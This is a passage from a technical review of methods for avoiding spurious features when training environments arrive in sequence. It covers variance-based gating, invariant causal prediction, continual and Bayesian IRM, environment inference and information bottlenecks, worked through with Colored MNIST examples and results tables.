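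Shuffling also stops the variance detector from working. When Javed and colleagues computed $v$ while training on random draws from a buffer of 500,000 examples, $v$ no longer identified the colour features. The colour correlation hardly changes across such draws, so the weight on green settles at one value, as the weight on 7 does.

### Learning features from images

With images, a method has to find useful features before it can gate them. Javed and colleagues wanted to train the feature extractor by gradient descent on $v$, but estimating $v$ well takes thousands to millions of steps, and backpropagating through all of them is impractical. They instead used a random search they call perturbations with backtracking.

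The network applies four small convolutional filters to the image and passes the result to a layer of 100 features, each rounded to 0 or 1. A linear classifier uses these features to make the prediction. Each search step randomly changes 0.001% to 0.3% of the weights in one layer, then refits the classifier. The search keeps a change to the filters if it lowers the sum of $v$, and a change to the feature layer if it lowers the loss. Otherwise it restores the old weights. It makes sense to use $v$ to judge the filters, since filters that treat red and green alike hide the colour from every later layer.

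For this test, the hidden correlation switched between 0.76 and 0.99, a much larger difference than before. Averaged over ten runs, the search reached 68.8% accuracy on the training stream and 68.7% with colour reversed. These similar results suggest that it had stopped using colour. The two best of 50 oracle IRM configurations reached 63.9% and 63.1% with colour reversed, though Javed and colleagues suspect that more careful tuning would close the gap with the search.

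These runs were not online, however, because waiting for $v$ to settle after every change would have been too slow. Instead, Javed and colleagues drew one batch from each hidden state, fitted a linear classifier to each batch, and summed the squared differences between the two sets of weights. This shortcut uses the same hidden information as oracle IRM. Over 100 trial changes, its values correlated with the online estimates at 0.91. A fully online search would therefore probably work, but the 68.7% came from runs that used the shortcut.

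In a control run with the colour correlation fixed at 0.85, the same search and settings gave 84.0% accuracy on the training stream and 14.0% with colour reversed. The network could therefore use colour, and it stopped doing so only when the correlation varied during training.

### When a moving weight misleads

The control also shows that more data does not help when a spurious correlation stays constant throughout training, because its weight then stays constant as well and nothing causes the gate to close. Very slow changes are a problem too. A colour appears in about half the examples, so $v$ mostly reflects the last 20,000 steps. Catching seasonal changes in a fast stream would require $\alpha$ and $\beta$ much closer to 1, which Javed and colleagues did not test. They name the random search as their method's main limitation, because it needs many samples when a network has many parameters.

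Closing a gate also lowers performance on the training stream, where the gated learner scored ten points less than the one that used colour. If labelled data keep arriving, it may be better to keep the changing part of the model and update it. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) does this for linear regression. It estimates a time-invariant component from the whole history and refits only the remainder on a recent window. In a simulation with ten predictors, the invariant component alone predicted better after a shift than ordinary regression on the whole history, and adding the refitted remainder beat refitting the entire model on recent data.

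More fundamentally, an unstable weight does not always belong to a spurious feature. Javed and colleagues treat unstable weights and spurious features as equivalent for linear prediction. That works in their benchmark because colour and digit are independent given the label, but it fails in the small regression from the first section, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. When the noise variance rises from 10 to 20, one weight falls and the other rises by the same amount, although only $X_2$ is spurious. The two weights would have equal variances, so neither gate would move.

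Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024) study this confusion in *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*. In one example, the regression weights change at two moments, but the mechanism that produces $Y$ changes only at the second. To tell such moments apart, they fit a regression on every subset of the variables. A moment counts as a causal change point only if no subset keeps the same coefficients and residual distribution across it. Hidden common causes can still produce a false signal, but the approach handles cases in which the weights of one full model are misleading.

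### Invariant causal prediction on time-ordered data

The idea of testing subsets over time comes from Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*. They call a set $S$ of predictors invariant if a single linear model,

$$Y_t = \mu + X_t^S \beta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

holds at every time $t$ with the same $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$, and with noise that is independent of the predictors. The predictors themselves may change in any way. For each candidate set, the test has three steps:

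1. Regress $Y$ on $X^S$ over the whole record and divide the residuals by their overall magnitude. If $S$ is invariant, the distribution of these scaled residuals does not depend on the unknown $\beta$ or $\sigma$, so random normal noise is enough to simulate it.
2. Cut the record into blocks at a grid of time points. Within each block, regress the scaled residuals on the predictors, then compare the coefficients and the leftover variances between blocks.
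3. Reject $S$ if the differences are larger than those in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the simulations.

The second step is necessary because a change may not show up in the residuals alone. Pfister and colleagues give the example of a slope that is 1 for the first 100 observations and −1 for the next 100. A regression on all 200 gives a slope near zero, and its residuals have the same distribution throughout, so the two slopes appear only in the separate regressions within blocks.

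The final estimate $\hat{S}$ contains the variables that appear in every accepted set. If $S^*$ is the true invariant set, then

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The test accepts $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the intersection contains nothing outside $S^*$. Under suitable causal assumptions, $S^*$ is the set of direct causes of $Y$. With hidden common causes, the guarantee is weaker and covers indirect causes too.

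This guarantee limits false inclusions but allows omissions. In the earlier regression, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. If the noise in $Y$ stays constant while the spread of $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ change over time, only $\{X_1\}$ is invariant, and with enough data the procedure returns it. If the spread of $X_1$ also stays constant, the distribution of $Y$ never changes, so the empty set is invariant too and the procedure returns nothing. It also returns nothing in the original version of the example, because the changing noise in $Y$ eventually makes the test reject every set. An empty answer is uninformative, but it is safer than the colour rule that the image search returned with colour fixed at 0.85.

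The method does not require the times of the changes as input. In simulations with two change points and 100 to 500 observations, Pfister and colleagues found that withholding the change points reduced power only slightly. With $n$ observations, the smallest change that the test can detect shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the test checks coefficients and variances separately. If a single statistic combines the two, the smallest detectable change in coefficients shrinks only at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$.

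Pfister and colleagues' real-data example uses monthly data from 1999 to 2017 on the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc. With four months of past values included, three of the five tests picked out the Swiss National Bank's foreign currency investments and Swiss GDP from nine candidates at the 5% level. Both are economically plausible, but nobody knows the true causes, and the example is presented only as an illustration.

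One drawback of using the procedure for sequential training is that it needs the whole record at once. It also has to consider every subset of the predictors, which means 4,096 subsets for the twelve features of Online Colored MNIST, and it assumes a linear model with normal noise.

### Tests that run while data arrive

Rerunning such a test whenever new data arrive creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% error rate gets a fresh chance to be wrong each time, so over a long enough sequence it will probably reject the true set at some point. Fokoué (2026), in *sHAIL-Causal*, deals with this by dividing a total error budget $\delta$ among all future tests. The test at the $t$-th arrival gets

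$$\delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2},$$

and these shares add up to exactly $\delta$ over an infinite sequence. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test has an error rate of 3.0% and the tenth 0.03%. Under the assumptions of the theorem, the true set passes the test at every arrival with probability at least $1-\delta$. Fokoué presents this as an advantage over invariant causal prediction but acknowledges that one could add the same budget to that method from outside.

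The procedure keeps all earlier environments and reruns its search on them, so it is a form of cumulative training. The simulations of how well it recovers the causal set used fixed collections of four or five environments, so they do not test the sequential guarantee. With nine candidate variables and 600 observations per environment, even an exhaustive search found the exact causal set in only two of eight runs, and a faster approximate search never found it.

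Conformal test martingales offer a cheaper way to monitor a stream continuously. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain them as a series of bets. Each new example gets a p-value that measures how unusual it is compared with reference examples. If the distribution has not changed, the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with one unit bets that they are not, for example by multiplying the current wealth by

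$$1 + \epsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

after each p-value $p$. The expected value of this factor is 1 if nothing has changed, so large gains are evidence of a change. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $c$ times its starting value by luck is at most $1/c$. An alarm at 100 times the starting wealth therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring goes on.

The choice of p-value determines which changes the test detects. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) introduces a version that compares each example only with others of the same label, so it detects changes in the relation between inputs and labels but not changes in how common each label is. Prinster and colleagues run two martingales to distinguish a change in the label given the input from a change in the inputs alone. Both methods can detect that a deployed model has become unreliable, but neither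 removes the spurious feature.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) makes that connection by turning the detector into a training penalty. The network has to predict the label using features in which the detector finds no change in distribution. In a test on Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half of the data and 60% in the second, and the method was not given the change point. When evaluated with the colour correlation reversed, it performed about as well as IRM that was given the change point. The method also worked on a two-dimensional problem in which the spurious correlation weakened gradually, so IRM had no separate environments to use.

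The penalty requires examples in their original order, but the method still trains on a stored data set, from which it repeatedly draws sequences. The computation needed for each penalty grows with the square of the sequence length. Majumdar also points out that features can pass the detector's test and still fail later if something changes at test time that never varied in the training data. For example, in a robot task where only the green and blue components of the table colour varied during training, the learned features could still depend on red.

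## Continual IRM: carrying a Bayesian prior from one environment to the next

A learner that no longer has its earlier data can also carry forward a probability distribution over its weights. Alesiani and colleagues base their method on this idea, objecting that the gates of Javed and colleagues work only for binary features. They combine variational continual learning (VCL) with the constraint that defines IRM, in three versions. After two environments in the sequential Colored MNIST experiment, all three versions beat every baseline, but their accuracies look more consistent with a mixture of using colour and guessing than with using shape.

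### From posterior to prior

In VCL, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, rather than a single value as in an ordinary network. At each training step, the learner draws $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and uses $\mu + \sigma\epsilon$ as the weight, so gradient descent can adjust both $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Suppose the learner has finished environment $t-1$ and holds the distribution $q_{t-1}$. In environment $t$, it looks for

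$$q_t = \arg\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{t-1}).$$

The first term is the average loss on the current data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. For two Gaussians with means $a$ and $b$ and the same standard deviation $s$, it equals $(a-b)^2/(2s^2)$. Moving a weight is therefore expensive if the earlier data pinned down its value and cheap if they left it uncertain. The learner needs no old examples, because $q_{t-1}$ stands in for them.

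This prior gives the learner no reason to prefer shape, so any preference for shape has to come from the IRM constraint. If the learner could apply Bayes' rule exactly, the order of the environments would not matter, and it would reach the same distribution as joint Bayesian training on the pooled data. For one image from each of the 80% and 90% environments, the total loss of the best common colour rule is 0.28 lower than that of the shape rule. After 1,000 images from each, the difference is about 280, so if the two rules started out equally probable, the colour rule would be about $e^{280}$ times as probable as the shape rule.

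### The constraint as a zero gradient

Alesiani and colleagues replace the minimisation inside each IRM constraint with the condition that the gradient is zero:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi) = 0 \;\text{ for all } e.$$

They present this as equivalent to IRM, but a zero gradient guarantees an optimum only if the loss is convex in $w$, as it is for a linear classifier with logistic loss on fixed features. Without convexity, the gradient can also be zero at a saddle point or a poor local minimum. The loss in the experiments is probably not convex, because Alesiani and colleagues found no advantage in separating the feature extractor from the classifier, and convexity fails if $w$ is the whole network.

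When all environments are available, the new condition does well on an easy linear problem, a larger version of the regression from the first section. Its mean squared error was about 0.18 on both the causal and the non-causal part, compared with 0.28 and 0.29 for IRM and about 0.83 and 0.82 for ERM.

The three continual methods all use distributions over weights and a KL term, but they bring in IRM differently.

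C-VIRMv1 adds the gradient penalty of IRMv1, computed on the current environment.

C-VIRMG adapts IRM games. It makes predictions with the average $\tfrac12(w + w_{t-1})$, where $w_{t-1}$ is a classifier drawn from the previous environment's distribution.

C-BVIRM imposes the zero-gradient condition as a constraint on the expected loss plus the KL term for the classifier. It solves this constrained problem with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard method that splits such problems into easier steps.

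In the joint version of ADMM, each environment $e$ has its own copy $w_e$ of the classifier, and there is one shared version $w$. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Update $w_e$ by gradient descent to lower the loss in environment $e$, with an extra cost for differing from $w$ and another for a nonzero gradient.
2. Set $w$ to the average of all the copies, each adjusted by the correction from step 3.
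3. Add the remaining difference between $w_e$ and $w$ to a running correction $u_e$.
4. Add the remaining gradient to a second running correction $v_e$.

An outer loop updates the features. The corrections grow as long as $w_e$ violates a condition, pushing it harder toward values that satisfy the condition. Alesiani and colleagues note that no general convergence results exist for this kind of problem.

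When environments arrive in sequence, the learner trains only the current environment's copy of the classifier. Step 2 averages this copy with the previous environment's final classifier, which stays fixed. Step 4 covers only the current environment because the learner can't compute a gradient on data it no longer has.

A zero-gradient condition in one environment does not rule out any representation, for the same reason that IRM with one environment reduces to ERM. For any features, the distribution over classifiers that minimises the current loss plus the KL terms already has zero gradient. The condition is therefore redundant, and C-BVIRM minimises the expected loss plus the KL terms. The experiments weight those terms by $\beta = 1$, which makes this the VCL objective above. Any difference between their results must then come from how each was trained. For example, C-BVIRM used dropout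 and VCL did not.

The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't fill this gap. It extends a generalisation theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues to linear models with distributions over weights, but only for $\beta = 0$, which removes the KL term. The guarantee also requires the gradient condition to hold in every training environment at once.

### What successive projections keep

Alesiani and colleagues also base an argument for the KL term on earlier work in causal discovery, which looked for causes in the intersection of what is invariant across environments. They argue that KL projections can compute such an intersection one environment at a time.

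The support of a distribution is the set of weights to which it gives nonzero density. Projecting $q$ onto a family $P$ means choosing the $p$ in $P$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. If $p$ put any probability on weights where $q$ has zero density, the divergence would be infinite, so the support of $p$ must lie inside the support of $q$. Repeating the projection for each new environment therefore never brings back weights that an earlier step ruled out.

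The theorem is correct, but it doesn't exclude any weights when the distributions are Gaussian, as they are in this method. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the intersection of any number of Gaussian supports is still the whole space, including weights that rely on colour.

Intersecting the environments' sets of predictors could find the shape rule if each set contained only the predictors that satisfy the IRM constraint in that environment. In the two-bit problem of Kamath and colleagues, those sets are two ellipses that share only the shape rule and the predictor that always outputs zero. To find this intersection when the environments arrive one after another, the learner would have to store the whole first ellipse. Bayesian updating instead concentrates probability on the predictors with the lowest loss, which use colour.

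The appendix gives a more concrete formula for combining the previous distribution $q^-$ with the distribution $q^*$ that is optimal for the current environment:

$$q^+ = \arg\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q^-) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q^*).$$

The solution is proportional to $\sqrt{q^-\,q^*}$. For two Gaussians with equal variance, this is a Gaussian with the same variance, centred halfway between their means. In the earlier example, the best colour logit was $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in the 90% environment and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in the 80% environment. The formula gives

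$$\frac{\ln 9 + \ln 4}{2} = \ln 6 \approx 1.79,$$

which is a confidence of 86% in colour. Joint ERM would have chosen a logit of 1.73, or 85%. A network that also used shape would keep a shape logit of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ throughout, so colour would still decide every image on which the two cues disagree.

Unequal variances don't help, because they turn the midpoint into a weighted average that still lies between 1.39 and 2.20. Javed and colleagues treated change in the colour weight as evidence that colour is spurious, but the projection averages that change out.

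### Accuracy on reversed colours

The experiments used the same sequence of environments as the baselines, with 1,000 images from each. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs, and the standard deviations of the test accuracies are in brackets.

| Method | Training accuracy, 2 environments | Test accuracy, 2 environments | Test accuracy, 6 environments | Test accuracy, 10 environments |
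|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-VIRMv1 | 51.4 | 46.0 (2.1) | 47.1 (3.0) | 31.0 (7.1) |
| C-VIRMG | 69.1 | 27.9 (8.5) | 27.5 (2.6) | 25.2 (4.5) |
| C-BVIRM | 71.3 | 29.6 (3.3) | 28.8 (4.1) | 21.8 (2.4) |

VCL, the best baseline on two environments, reached 24.9%. All three methods improve on it, but none reaches the 50% that guessing would give. Alesiani and colleagues write that their extensions of both IRM and IRM games exceed 45% on the test data, but only C-VIRMv1 does.

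C-VIRMv1 is also close to chance on its training data, with 51.4% accuracy there and 46.0% at test. A network that had learned shape would score up to 75% on both, so C-VIRMv1 seems to have learned very little.

Comparing training and test accuracy gives a rough check on all three methods. Suppose a network follows colour on a fraction $c$ of the images and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is $50 + 35c$ per cent in training, where colour is right 85% of the time on average, and $50 - 40c$ per cent at test. We can therefore calculate $c$ from the training accuracy and use it to predict the test accuracy of a network that ignores shape.

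| Method | Share of images classified by colour, from training accuracy (%) | Predicted test accuracy without shape (%) | Measured test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-VIRMv1 | 4 | 48.4 | 46.0 |
| C-VIRMG | 55 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| C-BVIRM | 61 | 25.7 | 29.6 |
| IRMv1, joint training on 50,000 images | 59 | 26.3 | 67.5 |

The first two methods do no better than they would by using colour and guessing. C-BVIRM is about four points above the prediction, which is little more than one standard deviation. It may have learned a little about shape, or it may have memorised some training images, which would raise its training accuracy and make the prediction too low. IRMv1 under joint training is far above its prediction, as expected of a network that uses shape.

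Tuning on the test environment probably contributed to these results. A network that has learned nothing scores 40 points higher there than a rule that uses only colour, so choosing settings by test accuracy favours those that prevent learning.

The weight of the KL term may be one such setting. Bayes' rule sums the losses of all the examples, but the objective as written averages them and leaves the KL term at full strength. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 1$, the prior would count 1,000 times as much as it should. If the code follows the formula, and the first prior is centred on zero as usual, this would make it hard for training to move the network away from its uninformative starting point. C-BVIRM reached 71.3% in training with the same $\beta$, so the KL weight can't be the whole explanation for C-VIRMv1. The gradient penalty in C-VIRMv1 may add to the problem, because it is zero for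 a network that always outputs zero.

The results with more environments also go against the intersection argument. Each new environment should have narrowed the set of surviving features, yet C-VIRMv1's accuracy fell from 47.1% with six environments to 31.0% with ten, and the other two methods declined as well. A network that followed colour on nearly half the images and guessed on the rest would also score about 31%.

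On clothing, Japanese characters and letters, C-VIRMv1 scored between 45.9% and 48.2%, and C-BVIRM between 32.1% and 36.3%. C-BVIRM's highest score was 38.8%, when the background was coloured instead of the digit. C-VIRMG scored just below VCL on the Japanese characters and on coloured backgrounds.

No independent group seems to have replicated these sequential results.

### Bayesian IRM when all environments are present

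A distribution over classifiers can help IRM when the learner uses it to compare environments. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses such a distribution under joint training to address overfitting.

Lin, Dong and colleagues start from the problem that a network can satisfy the IRM constraint by memorising its training data. If it fits every training example perfectly, its loss is zero in every environment, and no classifier can do better in any of them. The constraint therefore holds even if the network relies on colour, and the gradient penalty is zero too. When they trained networks with ERM on Colored MNIST, the IRM penalty eventually vanished, although changing the colour still affected 60% to 70% of the test predictions.

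Their method keeps an ordinary feature extractor and puts a distribution only on the classifier. For the current features, it estimates one distribution $q$ from the pooled data and another, $q^e$, from each environment. The penalty for environment $e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q^e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big],$$

or how much better an environment's own classifiers do than the shared ones. To save time, the method gets each $q^e$ from $q$ with a single gradient step on that environment's data.

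In the colour example, with very narrow distributions, the shared colour rule has a total loss of 0.845 over the two environments, and separately fitted rules have a total of 0.825, so the penalty is the difference, 0.020. For shape the penalty is zero, because the same rule is best in both environments. Switching to shape raises the ordinary loss by 0.28, so shape becomes the better choice when the penalty weight is above about 14. The penalty counts the gap between logits of 2.20 and 1.39 against colour, while the continual methods average over it.

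The benefit is largest when data are scarce. The figures below are percent test accuracies on Colored MNIST, with both training environments available.

| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 images | 10,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 21.0 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 58.7 | 35.6 | 26.2 |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 60.0 |

With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM scored 66.7% in training and 66.4% at test, so the gain does not come from guessing. By contrast, when Lin, Dong and colleagues applied ordinary regularisation to IRMv1, raising its weight decay from zero to 0.1, its test accuracy rose from 21.8% to 50.4% but its training accuracy fell from 95.2% to 50.5%. C-VIRMv1's results resemble those of IRMv1 with a weight decay of 0.1.

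Bayesian IRM also led on two harder image sets. It reached 78.1% on photographed objects pasted onto coloured backgrounds, against 71.4% for IRMv1. On small photographs joined to digits that served as the spurious cue, it reached 59.3% and IRMv1 reached 51.3%. *A Bit More Bayesian* describes another joint method, which puts distributions on network weights, but the method reached only 50.2% on Colored MNIST with 50,000 images. Lin, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the label noise. The method matches the outputs of images that share a label, and noisy labels give some images from different classes the same label.

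The table also suggests that IRMv1 might have done poorly if trained jointly on the sequential experiment's 2,000 images, since it scored only 26.2% with 5,000. Part of the earlier gap between joint and sequential training is therefore probably due to sample size, even though the sequential learner would still have failed with more images.

Applying this penalty to environments that arrive one after another would not be simple. The learner could store each environment's distribution over classifiers, but that distribution is only valid for the features it was computed with. Computing the penalty also requires the loss on each environment's data, so the learner would have to keep some examples or freeze the feature extractor.

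### Environments inferred from the data

The highest accuracy for a continual method in the paper is 68.4%, which C-VIRMv1 reached in a test that was not sequential. It used the artificial environments of EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, construct and use in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
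2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRM gradient penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments with an invariance method.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance separates examples where this feature agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. In Colored MNIST, ERM comes close to a pure colour rule, so colour is always right in one inferred environment and always wrong in the other. With the colour logit of $\ln 9$, the gradient $s(\sigma(s)-a)$ is −0.22 where colour is right and 1.98 where it is wrong, a much larger difference than between the original environments. Shape is right 75% of the time in both groups, so the gradient for the shape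 rule is zero in each.

The method also helps on less artificial images. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that usually show water birds over water and land birds over land, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18% relative to standard training.

With both Colored MNIST environments pooled into 50,000 images, inferring new environments raised the test accuracy of C-VIRMv1 from 66.6% to 68.4% and that of IRMv1 from 67.5% to 68.0%. When Alesiani and colleagues ran C-VIRMv1 with EIIL on one original environment, its test accuracy was 16.5% with 1,000 images, 50.4% with 10,000 and 67.3% with 50,000. In each of these runs, the learner had all its images from the start.

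The distributions over weights contributed little to these results. With 50,000 images from one environment, C-VIRMv1 was 0.1 points ahead of IRMv1 with EIIL, though the gap was 7.5 points with 10,000 images. The prior weight listed for these experiments is $10^{-6}$, compared with $\beta = 1$ in the sequential ones, so the KL term had almost no effect. A sequential learner could split each new environment itself, but the 16.5% result suggests this would work poorly with 1,000 images per environment.

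Splitting the data in this way also assumes that the stronger cue is the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that input-label pairs alone cannot identify the invariant features, and they illustrate the problem with two processes:

- Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, and colour agrees 80% and 90% of the time.
- Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, and shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time.

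Once the two environments are pooled in equal parts, both processes give exactly the same distribution of shape, colour and label. But shape is the invariant feature in the first and colour in the second, so any method that sees only the pooled data must fail on at least one of them. Lin, Tan and colleagues built both data sets, reversed the spurious cue at test, and measured test accuracy:

| Method | Shape invariant (%) | Colour invariant (%) |
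|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL did well only when colour was spurious. When colour was the invariant feature, it treated colour as the shortcut and relied on shape.

To get around this, ZIN uses additional information about each example, such as its location or when it was recorded. From this information, it learns to assign examples to environments in the way that maximizes the invariance penalty. The penalty has the same form as in Bayesian IRM, but with single classifiers instead of distributions over classifiers. Data that arrive in sequence already have a time index, but ZIN trains on the whole collection at once, so a learner would have to keep its earlier examples to use ZIN.

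## Information bottleneck methods for sequential environments

An information bottleneck limits how much information a network keeps about its input. The network then cannot use every feature, which might force it to drop spurious ones. Two papers apply this idea to environments that arrive one after another. On its own, however, a tight limit favours the feature that carries the most information about the label, which is colour in the usual Colored MNIST environments.

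### What a bottleneck keeps

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. As *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) recounts, later work made it practical for deep networks by using a noisy representation and penalising its distance from a simple fixed distribution. If $Z = \Phi(X)$ is the representation, the objective is

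$$\max_{\Phi}\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The first term rewards information about the label, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each bit that the representation keeps about the input.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, one can work out what this objective selects. A cue that agrees with a balanced label with probability $a$ carries

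$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about it. Colour that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, while shape, which is right 75% of the time, carries 0.19. Keeping either cue costs one bit. Keeping both costs 1.88 bits, a little less than two because each cue partly predicts the other. Colour alone therefore scores $0.53 - \beta$, shape alone $0.19 - \beta$, both together $0.60 - 1.88\beta$, and an empty representation zero.

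| Colour reliability | Bits from colour | Bits from shape | Bits from both | Values of $\beta$ that keep both | Values of $\beta$ that keep one cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.21 | below 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.19 (shape) |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.28 (colour) |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.60 | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.53 (colour) |

No value of $\beta$ selects shape alone in the 80% or 90% environment. A small $\beta$ keeps both shape and colour, but the best predictor still follows colour whenever the two cues conflict.

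With real images, a bottleneck favours colour even more, because a digit's shape takes more than one bit to describe. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) makes this point about Colored MNIST and warns that a plain bottleneck may use colour as a shortcut. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem, in which a tight bottleneck keeps dominant features and discards subtle ones that may matter for generalisation, while a loose one lets noise through.

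### Why label noise matters

Compression does help when there is no label noise. Shape then carries a full bit about the label and colour adds nothing, so dropping colour saves bits without losing information about the label. With noise, colour contains information about the final label that shape lacks.

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse linear models trained on all environments jointly. They prove that when the invariant features contain everything the input reveals about the label, a bottleneck can find a predictor that works in every environment, even in classification problems where ERM and IRM fail. When the invariant features contain only part of that information, they prove for regression that the bottleneck alone fails, but IRM succeeds if there are more than twice as many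 environments as input dimensions. Combining the bottleneck with IRM works in both cases, under the theorem's assumptions.

The practical version adds the variance of the representation to the IRMv1 objective. Variance is a proxy for entropy, the amount of information in the representation, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the variance sets an upper limit on the entropy. The figures below are percentage test accuracies, all from joint training. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and COCO contains photographs of everyday objects.

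| Method | Colored MNIST, noisy labels | Colored MNIST, no label noise | Terra Incognita | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8 | 60.3 | 49.8 | 22.7 |
| Bottleneck alone | 50.2 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 31.7 |
| IRMv1 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 18.5 |
| IRMv1 with bottleneck | 67.7 | 71.8 | 54.1 | 25.1 |

The 50.2% accuracy is no better than guessing, although it is well above ERM's, and the standard deviation over runs was only 0.5 points. The penalty may have stopped the network from learning either cue. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues followed the original Colored MNIST tuning procedure, which used test data and so favors settings that have this effect.

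The bottleneck did better on the two photographic data sets, which Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues assume resemble the noise-free case because people label a photograph of an animal by looking at the animal. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) also assumes that labels depend only on the invariant part of the image. It argues that a network has limited capacity, so keeping information about an environment's visual style leaves less room for invariant features. This reasoning does not apply to the original Colored MNIST, where using colour improves predictions on the training data.

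### Adding a comparison between environments

To penalise colour for being unstable, the objective needs an invariance term. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, write the combined objective for joint training as

$$\max_{\Phi}\; I(Z;Y) - \lambda\, I(Y;D \mid Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z),$$

where $D$ is the index of the environment. The middle term measures how much knowing the environment would improve a prediction that already uses $Z$. Li, Shen and colleagues estimate it by training two classifiers on the same representation and giving $D$ to only one of them. If that classifier has a lower loss, the relation between the representation and the label differs between environments.

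When the 80% and 90% environments are mixed equally, the middle term is 0.014 bits for colour and zero for shape. In the pooled data, colour carries 0.20 bits more information about the label than shape does, so shape becomes the better single cue when $\lambda$ exceeds about 14. The Bayesian IRM penalty gave the same threshold because it measures the same gap between shared and separate classifiers.

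The bottleneck term helps when there are too few environments for the invariance term to exclude every combination of spurious features. Including such a combination increases the information kept about the input, so a large enough $\beta$ makes the penalty high enough to exclude it, but can also exclude useful invariant features. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* presents its comparison of IRM variants as empirical support for combining invariance with the information bottleneck.

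As with IRM, there is nothing to compare when only one environment is available. The middle term is then zero for every representation, so the objective reduces to the ordinary information bottleneck. A sequential method has to keep something from earlier environments to replace the missing comparison.

### The gated information bottleneck

Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021), in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*, place the bottleneck at the input. They multiply each raw feature by a trainable number,

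$$\tilde{X} = m \odot X, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1,$$

and the network makes its prediction from $\tilde{X}$. A value near zero hides a feature from the network, and a value near one leaves it almost unchanged. Unlike the common variational version of the bottleneck, the method needs no approximating distribution.

The mask is meant to drop spurious correlations and gradually select the most useful features as the learner meets new environments. A plain bottleneck does not measure whether a feature's relation to the label has changed, whereas the gates of Javed and colleagues closed because a weight had varied over time.

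Alesiani, Yu and Yu report that the method performs well when environments arrive in sequence, where they say IRM fails. How much we can learn about the mask from such a result depends on the order of the environments. Suppose colour agrees with the label 60% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the last and 10% at test.

This order would make the task much easier. The best predictor for the first environment gives shape a log-odds contribution of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and colour only $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so shape determines its prediction on every image. With enough data, even ERM could learn this predictor from the first environment alone and score 75% at test. A learner that stopped training there would keep this score without detecting that colour is spurious.

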